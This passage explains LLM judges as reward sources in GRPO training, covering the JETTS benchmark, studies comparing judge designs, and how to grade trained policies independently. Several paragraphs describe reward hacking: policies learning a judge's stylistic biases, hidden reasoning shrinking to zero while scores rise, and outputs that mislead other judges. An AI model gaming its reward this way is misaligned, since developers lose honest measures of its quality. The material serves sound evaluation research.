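If a developer applies the formula to each reward, a pass becomes (1 − 0.40) / 0.55 ≈ 1.09 and a fail becomes −0.40 / 0.55 ≈ −0.73. These rewards have the right average, but the advantages do not change, because the formula only shifts and rescales the rewards and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes.

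### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

An audit measures the quality of a judge's verdicts, but the developer wants a better policy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested how well one predicts the other. Their benchmark, JETTS, measures how much a judge improves another model's output without any training. The score is

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy),

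where p_greedy is the model's performance at temperature 0, p_judge its performance when the judge chooses among candidates, and p_oracle its performance with perfect choices. A negative score means that the judge did harm.

On RewardBench, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the judge Skywork-Critic differed by only about 4%. On JETTS, where they had to choose the best of ten responses, the larger version scored 0.177 and the smaller one 0.039. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its pairs come from different models, so a judge can often tell the answers apart by style. In JETTS, all ten responses come from the same model, as do the responses that GRPO compares.

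The benchmark also tests step scoring directly. The judge compares ten partial solutions, keeps the five it rates best and repeats this after every new step. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.138, while a process reward model with 7 billion scored 0.195. The judges were specialised models from 2024, most of them trained to assess finished responses, so the gap may well be smaller today.

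A difference between the tasks could explain why JETTS seems to conflict with the finding that cheap judges do well on citations. A citation judge is given the source and answers a narrow question, while a JETTS judge has to work out unaided which solution is heading towards the right answer. *QUBRIC* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that with detailed rubrics, a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge as a source of rewards.

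Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a more direct test in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), using judges that supplied the rewards in training. The policies answered medical and scientific questions, and the judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10.

Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence for ratings, because if the two methods were equally good, ratings would still do at least this well about 23% of the time. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made the judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings. Ratings probably did better because they produced fewer ties, so GRPO could learn from more groups of attempts.

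Two other changes to the judge had more consistent effects. Checking all the criteria in one call usually made the verdicts less accurate and led to the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Writing the verdict before the explanation led to the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in 5 of 8. Accuracy is therefore still worth having, but it isn't enough to decide which judge to use.

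The study's measure of accuracy is also imperfect, because three models voted on the correct verdicts, with no human labels. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained policies, and it belongs to the same family as the stronger training judge. Some of the advantage of ratings could come from preferences the two models share.

Other training experiments had similar results. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained a better policy than larger judges did, possibly because the larger judges gave nearly the same high reward to many attempts in a group. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges with similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily under both, but on other tests the policy trained with one judge kept improving while the policy trained with the second collapsed.

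An audit can therefore rule a judge out, but it can't guarantee that training will work. A judge that passes still needs a short trial training run, and the developer has to measure the results with something other than the judge's own score.

### Grading the trained policy

The judge that gave the rewards is the wrong one to grade the trained policy. In the earlier notation, training raises q + b, the true quality plus the judge's systematic error. The same judge's grade is also q + b, so it rises whether the policy has improved its reasoning or has only learned to use the bullets the judge favors. Testing on new problems doesn't help, because the judge makes the same systematic error on those too.

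*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a model report from October 2026, describes an extreme case of a problem that more calls to the judge could not have revealed. The judge scored only the policy's answers and was not given its hidden reasoning. When the developers also rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score went up.

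The same thing happens with rewards that don't involve a judge. In the *SeekJudge* experiments, policies trained on a rule-based check had the highest success rate in training, where that check also measured success. On test tasks, policies trained with *SeekJudge* did 3.3 points better on average.

A judge from another model family is a better check, but it may share some of the first judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies can learn to produce outputs that mislead other judges as well as the one that trained them. Yang and colleagues describe a related risk that a judge and policy continually updated together can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stalls.

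For the paper order and similar problems, a program can check the final answers, and annotators can compare solutions from before and after training without knowing which is which. The problems should be ones the developer hasn't used for training, tuning the judge or choosing between versions of the policy. If the judge's scores have risen by two points but the annotators see no difference, the policy has probably learned to get higher scores without writing better solutions.
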